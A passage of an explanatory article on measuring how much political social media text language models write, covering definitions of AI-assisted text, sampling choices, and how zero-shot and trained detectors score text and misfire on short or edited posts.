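# How much political social media text is written by language models, and how the share is measured

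## What counts as a political post written by a language model?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, called a token, and writes by making these predictions one after another. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser has been able to ask a language model for a post about a tax, a war or a candidate. Researchers have been trying ever since to estimate how much of the political text on social media comes from language models.

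Estimates of the share of machine-written posts differ widely. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, found machine-written text in 1.37% of 24.7 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election on X (formerly Twitter). Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, put the share above 40% for LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words. Max Spero runs Pangram, a company that sells a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text.

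Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues took posts of any length that matched a list of election keywords, from July to September 2024. Nearly two years later, Spero counted posts on every subject on a professional network, but only those that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past. They also used different detectors. Neither figure gives the share of all political posts, across all platforms, that are written by language models.

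### From spell-check to full generation

Software can make small changes to a political post or write all of it. The table shows versions of an invented post about a bus route, ranging from one a person typed themselves to one a model wrote from a one-line request.

| What the software did | The post | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | councl wants to cut the 14 bus. my mum gets that bus to dialysis. vote no tuesday | 0 |
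| A spell-checker fixed one word and the capitals | Council wants to cut the 14 bus. My mum gets that bus to dialysis. Vote no Tuesday. | 0.06 |
| A language model polished the draft | The council wants to cut the 14 bus. My mum takes that bus to dialysis. Please vote no on Tuesday. | 0.25 |
| A language model rewrote the draft and kept its facts | For my mum, the 14 bus is the way to dialysis. Now the council wants it gone. On Tuesday, vote no. | 0.86 |
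| A language model answered the request "post against cutting the 14 bus, vote is Tuesday" | Public transport is a lifeline, not a luxury. Cutting the 14 bus would leave seniors and working families behind. Vote no on Tuesday. | 1 |

The last column gives the edit ratio. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of word changes that turn the human draft into the edited text, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The polished post has twenty words. It replaces two words of the draft and adds three, so its ratio is 5/20, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Fully generated text has a ratio of 1 by convention.

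Machine-written text is text whose wording a language model produced, regardless of who requested or posted it. In AI-assisted text, either a person writes a draft and a model edits, polishes or translates it, or a model writes a draft and a person revises it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) treats revising machine drafts, known as post-editing, as a widely studied method of joint writing.

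The spell-checked post counts as human-written and the polished one as AI-assisted. The rewritten post is harder to classify because the person supplied every fact and the model supplied nearly all the phrasing, so it fits either definition. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) separates this case from full generation. In its heavy-rewriting category, a model restructured a news article but kept the facts. In its fully generated category, a model expanded a brief introduction into an article, supplying the content as well as the phrasing.

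Fully generated posts also vary in how much a person contributed. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) uses six levels, from G0 for text that a person wrote alone, through G1 for autocomplete, to G5 for text produced by a multi-step pipeline. It puts short prompts and detailed prompts on separate levels. If a campaign worker writes a 300-word brief and a model turns it into an 80-word post, the post is still machine-written because the model chose all the words, even though the worker did most of the thinking.

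Text edited by a language model differs from text generated by one. Shan and colleagues compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with 273,420 edited ones. Generated text had a wider vocabulary than human text, by about two standard deviations, and more even word frequencies, by about one. Edited text had only a slightly wider vocabulary than the human original, and its word frequencies were if anything less even. A detector trained on fully generated posts may therefore classify an edited post as human.

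There is also no obvious scale for how much a model has edited a post. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing (how much of the text the model changed) by its intensity (how heavily it changed that text). Light edits to 80% of a post, at intensity 0.25, score 0.2, the same as completely replacing 20% of it.

Counting these posts requires a cutoff somewhere in this range. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, label each token as human, AI or mixed, and call a document AI text once the fraction of AI tokens reaches a threshold. A post of 100 tokens, 40 of them from a model, counts as AI text at a threshold of 10% but as human text at 50%. In two of the test collections they examined, every document was labelled "AI", although some contained no AI tokens. They also describe a rule that flags a sentence only if the prompt behind it went beyond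 permitted uses such as polishing. If only polishing were permitted, this rule would flag the last post in the table, but whether it flagged the rewritten one would depend on how polishing was defined.

Counting AI-assisted or mixed text as machine-written can double a published figure. Among long-form articles on X, Spero counted 23.9% as fully machine-written and another 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed, so including the second group raises the share from 24% to 47%. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran Pangram's detector on the posts of US election candidates. They counted its "Mixed" label as AI and got a share of 8.2% of 15,714 X posts.

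### Machine text, bots and falsehoods

In public debate, people often confuse machine-written posts with bots, which are accounts run by software, and with false or deceptive posts. Each can occur without the others.

Suppose a city councillor asks a chatbot for a post with the opening hours of the polling stations, checks the hours and publishes it by hand. A language model wrote the post, but the account is not a bot and the content is true. Gueorguieva and colleagues distinguish this kind of routine campaign writing from deceptive use. They observe that nearly all US state laws on AI in elections target "materially deceptive" content, so those laws don't cover the councillor's post.

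An account that publishes every roll-call vote from a fixed template ("Senate passes S. 214, 52 to 48") is a bot, but its posts are accurate and no language model writes them.

People can spread false information without bots or language models. Chen and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 US election, six years before ChatGPT, in which 0.1% of Twitter users accounted for nearly 80% of the fake news shared. They add that such heavy spreaders are often pundits and other politically active people with large followings.

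Bot accounts and machine-written posts overlap, which helps explain why people confuse them. Chen and colleagues ran accounts through Botometer, a tool that rates how automated an account seems from 0 to 1. The most influential sharers of AI-generated text and images scored higher than the rest, but their scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6. Only a score above about 0.5 suggests automation, so some of these accounts behave like bots and others like people. A count of bots therefore cannot stand in for a count of machine-written posts. A detector's flag is also no evidence that a post is false.

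### Which posts enter the count

Researchers have identified political posts by keyword, forum, author and classifier. Chen and colleagues used the names of politicians, events and issues as keywords, an approach that would miss the post about the 14 bus because it names no party or candidate. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) sorted posts by forum in *Machines in the Crowd?*, a study of 51 communities on Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion boards. They found that the machine-written share in r/politics did not exceed 1.28% in any month from 2022 to 2024. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted by author, counting everything a candidate's account posted during the campaign, including holiday greetings.

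The fourth method can catch many political posts that the others miss. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, sorted 17,053 Facebook pages and groups into types by their titles, then had a language model classify each of about 187 million posts as political or not. The 458 pages classed as political carried 16.3% of the political posts, compared with 43.7% for news pages and 30.8% for pages about cooking, sport and other non-political subjects. A researcher who sampled only the political pages would have missed more than four fifths of the political posts, and almost 30% of the posts they collected would not have been political.

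Most studies also exclude short posts, because detectors need a certain amount of text. La Cava and colleagues required 250 tokens, which left them 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. Gueorguieva and colleagues required 70 tokens, and Spero more than 50 words. The posts that studies keep differ from the ones they discard. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* breaks Pangram's results down by length. On X, the detector flagged 9% of posts between 50 and 250 words and 29% of longer ones. On Reddit, it flagged 3% and 13%. Dividing the flagged posts by all posts, including the short ones, assumes that people wrote every short post.

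The share of posts long enough to test also changes over time. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), the fraction of sampled posts with at least 200 characters rose from 54% to 75% in forums where people ask for information, and from 21% to 42% in the comparison forums. If longer posts are more often machine-written, the measured share will rise as posts get longer, even if model use does not increase among posts of any given length.

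### Posts, accounts or views

On a hypothetical platform, 1,000 accounts publish 10,000 political posts in a month, which get a million views in total. Ten accounts publish 80 machine-written posts each, and each post gets 10 views. Another 200 people each use a model for one post, and each of those posts gets 60 views. Humans write all the other posts.

| Unit | Total | Machine-written | Share |
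|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 800 + 200 = 1,000 | 10% |
| Accounts | 1,000 | 210 with at least one such post | 21% |
| Views | 1,000,000 | 8,000 + 12,000 = 20,000 | 2% |

All three shares describe the same month. The share of accounts also depends on whether occasional users count, since only ten accounts, or 1%, use a model for most of their posts. A single post can greatly change the share of views. If one of the 200 occasional users is a senator whose machine-written post gets 200,000 views instead of 60, the machine-written share of views rises from 2% to about 18%, while the other two shares stay the same.

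In two studies, a small share of accounts produced most of the machine-written text. In the election posts that Chen and colleagues studied, 1.37% of posts were machine-written, but 5.5% of accounts had shared at least one. About 3% of those sharers, or some 5,000 of the 3.1 million accounts studied, produced 80% of the machine-written text. La Cava and colleagues traced all the machine-written comments in their Reddit sample to about 2% of active users.

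Influence depends on views, which are the hardest to measure because platforms hold the data. Zaman and colleagues came close by recording which pages their volunteers followed. Political posts made up 28% or 33% of all posts in their collection, depending on the tally, but only 18% of posts from the pages the average user followed. Spero's sample contains posts that at least one extension user scrolled past, with each post counted once however many users saw it, so it gives neither the share of posts on a platform nor the share of views.

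### The two error rates

Behind each of these shares stands a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose one examines 1,000 posts, of which a language model wrote 50.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human-written | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the fraction of machine-written posts that the detector flags, here 40/50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written posts that it flags, here 38/950, or 4%. The detector flags 78 of the 1,000 posts, or 7.8%, although only 5% are machine-written, and people wrote almost half of the flagged posts. If nobody used a model, the detector would still flag 4% of posts.

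Detectors differ widely in how often they raise false alarms and how often they catch machine-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on the same 20,100 web pages from a control period, used as a baseline for false alarms. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 pages, or 7.9%, while a newer version of Pangram's detector flagged 2. The open detector caught 36% of machine-written non-English text, and Pangram's caught 71%.

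The estimated share also depends on the detection threshold. La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT, which gives the probability that a text is machine-written, and flagged a comment only at 0.99 or above. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimate. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text, and the flagged share alone can't show how much of the increase comes from each.

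False positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, Pangram puts the false-positive rate of the model behind Spero's figures at 0.01%, which would explain almost none of the 40% on LinkedIn. But a rate of 1.4% could produce all of the 1.37% that Chen and colleagues reported for an election discussion, even if no posts were machine-written. For this reason, some researchers correct the flagged share for the detector's error rates before they report an estimate.

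## How does a detector tell machine text from human text?

A detector's error rates depend on what it measures. "Zero-shot" detectors pass a text through a language model and record how probable each word is under the model's predictions. They are called zero-shot because they need no labelled examples. "Supervised" detectors are neural networks trained on many labelled examples of human and machine writing. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 existing detectors into these two kinds. Unlike watermarking, neither kind needs the cooperation of whoever operates the model that wrote the text.

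### Scores from a language model's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot mostly picks tokens with high probabilities. People choose words for what they mean, so they use improbable ones more often. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in a text. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. Many papers report this average with its sign reversed, as log-perplexity, so low perplexity suggests machine text.

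A detector that uses only perplexity can misclassify text on an unusual subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Scored without that request, the answer had a log-perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, because the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. Such a detector would have labeled the answer human. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that perplexity-based detectors can also mistake human text for machine text when it was in the models' training data, as with the Declaration of Independence.

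*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each passage with 100 slightly altered copies of itself. To make each copy, it removes pairs of neighbouring words until about 15% of the passage is gone, and a language model fills the gaps. Another model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy. Small changes to machine text usually lower its log-probability, because the original is already near a local maximum. Small changes to human text may raise or lower it. The score is the log-probability of the original minus the average over the copies. Mitchell and colleagues show that this difference approximates the curvature of the log-probability function around the passage, so the method is known as a curvature test.

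AUROC measures a detector's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. On news articles written by a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

Scoring a hundred altered copies of every passage is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the copies with alternative tokens drawn from predictions that the model makes in a single pass. Their standardised score is

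$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in passage $x$. The program draws alternative tokens at each position and sums their log-probabilities across the passage in the same way. These alternative totals have mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3. If the same model draws and scores the tokens, text drawn at random from that model would also score 0 on average. The test therefore relies on generated text favouring likely tokens more strongly than random draws do. On the same news articles and hardware, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes.

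Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models and divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

$$B(s)=\frac{\text{log-perplexity of the text } s}{\text{log cross-perplexity of the two models on } s}$$

The numerator measures how surprising the text's tokens are to one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first model at the same positions. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays roughly stable. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if the ratio is below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

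Suppose a person types "Polls shut at teatime." and a chatbot, asked for a slogan for a badger running for mayor, writes "Badgers build better boroughs." If each word is one token and its surprise is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, then a probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1, 1/4 gives 2 and 1/32 gives 5. Suppose the model had four candidates for each word of the person's sentence, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their average surprise, weighted by probability, is 1.75. For each word of the slogan, suppose the model had one candidate at 1/4 and 24 at 1/32, which gives an average surprise of 4.25.

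| Word | Probability | Surprise | Average surprise of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1/4 | 2 | 1.75 |
| shut | 1/8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| at | 1/2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| teatime | 1/8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Total, person | | 9 | 7 |
| Badgers | 1/32 | 5 | 4.25 |
| build | 1/4 | 2 | 4.25 |
| better | 1/4 | 2 | 4.25 |
| boroughs | 1/4 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Total, chatbot | | 11 | 17 |

The average log-probability is −9/4 = −2.25 for the person's sentence and −11/4 = −2.75 for the chatbot's slogan, so on this measure the person looks more like the machine. The Fast-DetectGPT score puts them in the right order, with (−9 + 7)/1.66 = −1.2 for the person and (−11 + 17)/2.60 = 2.3 for the chatbot, where 1.66 and 2.60 are the standard deviations of the totals. If the two models in Binoculars make identical predictions, the cross-perplexity equals the average surprise of the candidates. The ratios are then 9/7 = 1.29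 for the person and 11/17 = 0.65 for the chatbot, which fall on the correct sides of the 0.901 threshold. Real detectors need much longer texts than these four-word examples.

In tests by its developers, Bao and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's short stories while flagging 1% of human ones. Hans and colleagues found that their detector, Binoculars, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones. Quaremba and colleagues ran both detectors on Reddit text from several models, some of it altered to escape detection, and Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT. La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT with a very strict cutoff for their Reddit count, so they probably missed many machine-written comments.

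### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier usually starts from an existing language model, often RoBERTa, which was released in 2019. The model converts a text into a list of numbers, and the developer adds a final layer that converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The developer then runs labelled human and machine texts through the network and adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. The developer does not specify which features of the writing should count. OpenAI trained RoBERTa classifiers on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2, and researchers still use them as a free baseline. According to Emi and Spero, OpenAI withdrew a later RoBERTa-based classifier in 2023 for low accuracy.

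The network learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so the choice of examples matters. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the machine texts were essays, the network could classify them perfectly just by recognising restaurant reviews. Emi and Spero avoid this with "mirror prompts", which ask a language model for a counterpart to each human document on the same topic and of the same length. To mirror a review, the prompt gives the star rating, the name of the business and the word count. To mirror an essay, they first ask a model for a title that fits it and then for an essay with that title. Some prompts include the opening sentences of the original, so that the model continues in the same style. They also remove giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay".

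Adding more pairs at random soon stops helping. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, but accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per genre and stayed below 98% even with a million examples in total. The network quickly learns to classify most documents correctly, and correct answers barely change its parameters. So they ran the partly trained classifier over the whole human pool and picked out up to 10,000 documents per genre that it wrongly flagged as machine-written. They had language models write a mirror of each, then trained the classifier again with the originals and mirrors added. This lowers the rate of false alarms because the added human texts are the ones that most resemble machine writing, and each is paired with a machine text on the same topic.

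This procedure cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on about 4 million human documents kept out of training. For Wikipedia articles, the worst genre used in training, the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are the vendor's own results, and the test documents came from the same pool as the training documents, so they provide little evidence of how the detector performs on kinds of writing that the pool lacked.

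The first version of GPTZero, another commercial detector, measured perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text, on the theory that people mix predictable sentences with surprising ones. GPTZero now labels a document as AI, mixed or human.

A trained detector can use less compute by leaving the language model unchanged. Quaremba and colleagues ran human and machine texts through an open-weight model, recorded its internal values at the last token, and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups. Fewer than 100 examples were enough for nearly full accuracy. On types of text they were not trained on, these detectors beat conventional trained classifiers by 11 AUROC points on a 100-point scale.

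### What independent tests found

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the most detailed independent tests of commercial detectors. The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They then had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 published writers, and on 297 passages that three newer models wrote from prompts of a few words. The table shows Jabarian and Imas's results at a cutoff of 0.5 and Epoch AI's at each detector's default setting. The ranges cover Jabarian and Imas's four models.

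| Detector | Human text flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Machine text missed, Jabarian and Imas | Human text flagged, Epoch AI | Machine text missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | not tested | not tested |

RoBERTa missed little machine text only because it flagged almost everything. In most genres its AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.65, close to guessing, which is unsurprising for a classifier trained on output from a 2019 model. Most of Originality.ai's false alarms in the Epoch AI test were on fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 passages by published short-story writers. All three commercial detectors missed more machine text, between 10% and 18%, when Epoch AI had the models imitate a particular author's style.

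Pangram flagged none of 1,992 human passages, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. Neither test is large enough to confirm the 0.01% rate that Pangram advertises, though both are consistent with it.

The "mixed" label needs more caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. GPTZero and Pangram both had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as a flag. In Epoch AI's test, neither detector labeled any human passage "mixed", so the problem may depend on the detector version or the kind of writing. This matters for Gueorguieva and colleagues' count of candidates' posts, because they treated "mixed" as AI.

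Error rates can also vary with the writer. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors examined 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had a model improve the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so machine assistance made them look more human to the detectors. Schnell cautions that these results may not hold for current systems. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, though this is again the vendor's own figure.

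Comparing native with non-native writers doesn't separate the effect of language skill from those of topic and background. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing documents by non-native speakers with the same documents after correction by human editors. The 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and admissions essays, came from the editing company where Jeong works. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. On the 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for log-rank, which uses each token's rank among a model's predictions.

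Much of that range comes from the cutoffs. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the average log-probability, this meant flagging any text with an average above −5, or a typical token probability of about 0.7%. Nearly all fluent English scores higher than that, and the method flagged 99.8% of the human documents. For Fast-DetectGPT, the cutoff fell at a score of 0, where Bao and colleagues had found that human texts cluster, and it flagged 25.2% of the human documents. Better cutoffs would have changed both figures. The study left out commercial detectors.

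The effect of editing on detectors is more robust, because each document is compared with its own unedited version. After human editors corrected the documents, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives MAGE's rates as 21.9% and 8.9%.) Park and colleagues suggest that editors make wording more predictable, which raises scores based on probability, while trained classifiers respond to other patterns.

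The two kinds of detector react to different things, so they may make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared Binoculars with an open trained model from Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 0.3% of such pages, but would miss every machine-written page that only one of them catches.

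### Lightly polished human text

Most of these tests use text that is either fully human or fully machine-written. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested human text that language models had edited. Five models polished each of 300 human texts from six genres, including emails and speeches, to different degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". Saha and Feizi kept the 14,713 versions that stayed close to the original in meaning and ran 12 detectors on them. They set each detector's cutoff to separate pure human from pure machine text as accurately as possible. Most detectors flagged between 1% and 8% of the unedited originals as machine-written.

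ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65% after extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Detectors flagged fewer texts on average when the newer GPT-4o did the polishing, but they still flagged 10% to 75% after minimal polishing, depending on the detector. In Saha and Feizi's printed example, GPT-4o did little more to a diary entry than add commas, fix capitals and italicize film titles.

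The Llama-2 figures probably overstate the effect of light editing, because the small model evidently often changed more than the prompt asked for. Saha and Feizi discarded any version whose meaning strayed too far from the original, which removed 38% of Llama-2's graded rewrites, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

Many detectors also failed to separate light polishing from heavy polishing. One RoBERTa classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when a language model was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%. The flagged share of a sample is therefore a poor measure of how much of the wording came from a model.

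Later work supports this. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had language models refine the abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the refined abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. The detectors also flagged 9–15% of recent original abstracts, but the researchers who wrote those may have used a model, so these flags aren't necessarily false positives.

Saha and Feizi count it as a false positive when a detector flags human text that a model has polished, but the flag would be correct in a count that includes AI-assisted posts. *SnapJudge* (2026) adds a third label, "AI-polished", for such text. Its developers had a model rewrite human passages once without changing the meaning, then trained the detector to recognise the results.

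### Experienced human readers

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that readers were only slightly better than chance at telling machine text from human text. Practice seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), cited by Jabarian and Imas, found that people who often use ChatGPT for their own writing recognise machine-written text accurately. Fortune (2025) adds that a panel of human evaluators can outperform automated tools in a controlled setting, but that this skill is not widespread and individuals can be inconsistent.

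Human readers are also slow. At half a minute per post, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to read the 24.7 million election posts that Chen and colleagues ran through a detector. Skilled readers could instead check random samples of the posts a detector flagged and the posts it didn't.

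## Why are political posts hard to classify?

Epoch AI tested its detectors on passages of about 500 words by published writers. The human-typed post about the 14 bus in the first section has 17 words, a misspelling and no capitals. Many political posts are just as short and informal, and supporters of different parties may write differently. These differences change a detector's error rates, so a rate measured on essays doesn't reliably predict how often it will misclassify posts.

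### Short posts

Many detectors average a score over a text's tokens. This average is noisier for short texts, so a short human post can look like machine text by chance. Similarly, a fair coin comes up heads at least 60% of the time in about 38% of runs of 10 tosses, but in only 0.3% of runs of 200.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived how quickly this problem grows. They consider a detector that flags any text whose average score is above a fixed threshold. If human texts have the same mean score at every length, the false-positive rate on texts of $n$ tokens is

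$$\alpha(n)=1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}\right)$$

Here $n_0$ is the length of the texts on which the developer set the threshold, and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate at that length. $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution lies, which is 2.326 when $\alpha$ is 1%.

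Suppose a developer sets a detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written texts of 200 tokens, and a researcher then runs the detector on posts of 50 tokens. At 200 tokens, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the human mean. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so scores on the 50-token posts are spread twice as widely. The threshold is then only 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and if scores follow a bell curve, the detector flags 12.2% of human posts instead of 1%. The rate is 5.0% at 100 tokens, 30.1% at 10 tokens, and over 20% for the post about the 14 bus, which has roughly 23 tokens.

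For some detectors, the mean score of human text changes with length. Janga and Zhan add a second term for this:

$$\alpha(n)=1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}+d(n)\right),\qquad d(n)=\frac{\mu_0(n_0)-\mu_0(n)}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n}}$$

The new term $d(n)$ is how far the mean human score at $n$ tokens lies below the mean at $n_0$ tokens, in standard deviations of an average over $n$ tokens. Here $\mu_0(n)$ is the mean score of human texts of $n$ tokens, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of a single token's score. The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, adjusts for neighbouring tokens being related. If $\rho$ is 0.54, then 100 tokens carry as much information as 54 independent ones. When short human texts score lower than long ones, $d(n)$ is positive and the false-positive rate falls, possibly below the rate the developer chose.

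Janga and Zhan tested both cases on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and on texts that two small open-weight models wrote on the same topics. They cut every text to between 10 and 200 tokens. The first two columns of the table show how much human text each detector flagged with a single 5% threshold set on the 200-token texts. The last two show how much machine text it caught with a separate 5% threshold for each length.

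| Tokens | Human text flagged, Binoculars | Human text flagged, average log-probability | Machine text caught, Binoculars | Machine text caught, average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

As texts get shorter, the two detectors' false alarm rates move in opposite directions. A language model predicts the first words of a text badly because it has no context yet, and those words make up most of a short text. The mean log-probability of human text was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10. Short human posts therefore fell well below the threshold for machine text, but so did short machine posts. Binoculars is a ratio of two measures of surprise, and both are high at the start of a text. This probably explains why its mean for human text stayed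 the same at every length, so its false alarms rose, as the simpler formula predicts.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept the average false-positive rate at 5.0% for every detector and length over 300 random splits of the data. But it cannot make up for the lack of information in short texts, and at 10 tokens Binoculars still missed about 90% of the machine-written text.

Janga and Zhan also give the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen true-positive rate:

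$$n^{*}=\frac{(\sigma_0 z_{1-\alpha}+\sigma_1 z_{1-\beta})^2}{\rho\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}$$

$\beta$ is the fraction of machine text that the detector misses, so the true-positive rate is $1-\beta$. $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token scores in machine text. For a true-positive rate of 80%, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842. In their simulation, both standard deviations are 1, the two means are 0.25 apart and $\rho$ is 0.54. To catch 80% of machine text with 1% false alarms, the detector needs 3.168²/(0.54 × 0.25²), or just under 300 tokens. If the means were half as far apart, it would need four times as many.

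For the average log-probability, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens, or more than 800 words, at a 5% false alarm rate. A standard 280-character post on X has room for about 60 tokens. The estimate is rough because the formula treats the means as constant, but they vary for this detector. Janga and Zhan ran their detectors on models that are now several years old and did not test a trained classifier.

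Other tests also found that detectors are less reliable on short texts. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, shortened student essays from about 300 words to 50, and all four of their detectors became less accurate. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it correctly cleared averaged 421. The most common length of the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

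Classifiers do better on short posts if their training data resemble the posts they classify. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, collected messages in 17 languages from Reddit and the messaging app Telegram, many of them about news and politics. They paired these with messages that language models wrote in place of the same users. On messages under 50 characters, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.62, and a classifier trained on such pairs had an AUROC of 0.92. On messages over 150 characters, the figures were 0.78 and 0.99.

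The advantage shrank on unfamiliar data. Trokhymovych and colleagues ran their classifiers on messages from Twitter accounts whose own posts had revealed that a language model was writing for them. The best AUROC for single messages was 0.72. Averaging the scores of all messages from an account raised it to 0.99, and about 20 messages per account were enough for 0.97. They caution that these bots were unusually easy to spot. Averaging also works only for accounts that use a model most of the time, so it would not help identify a senator who used a chatbot once.

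### Informal and imitated style

Even when a threshold suits the length of a text, it can wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's threshold for the average log-probability flagged close to 5% of all their human texts, but 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

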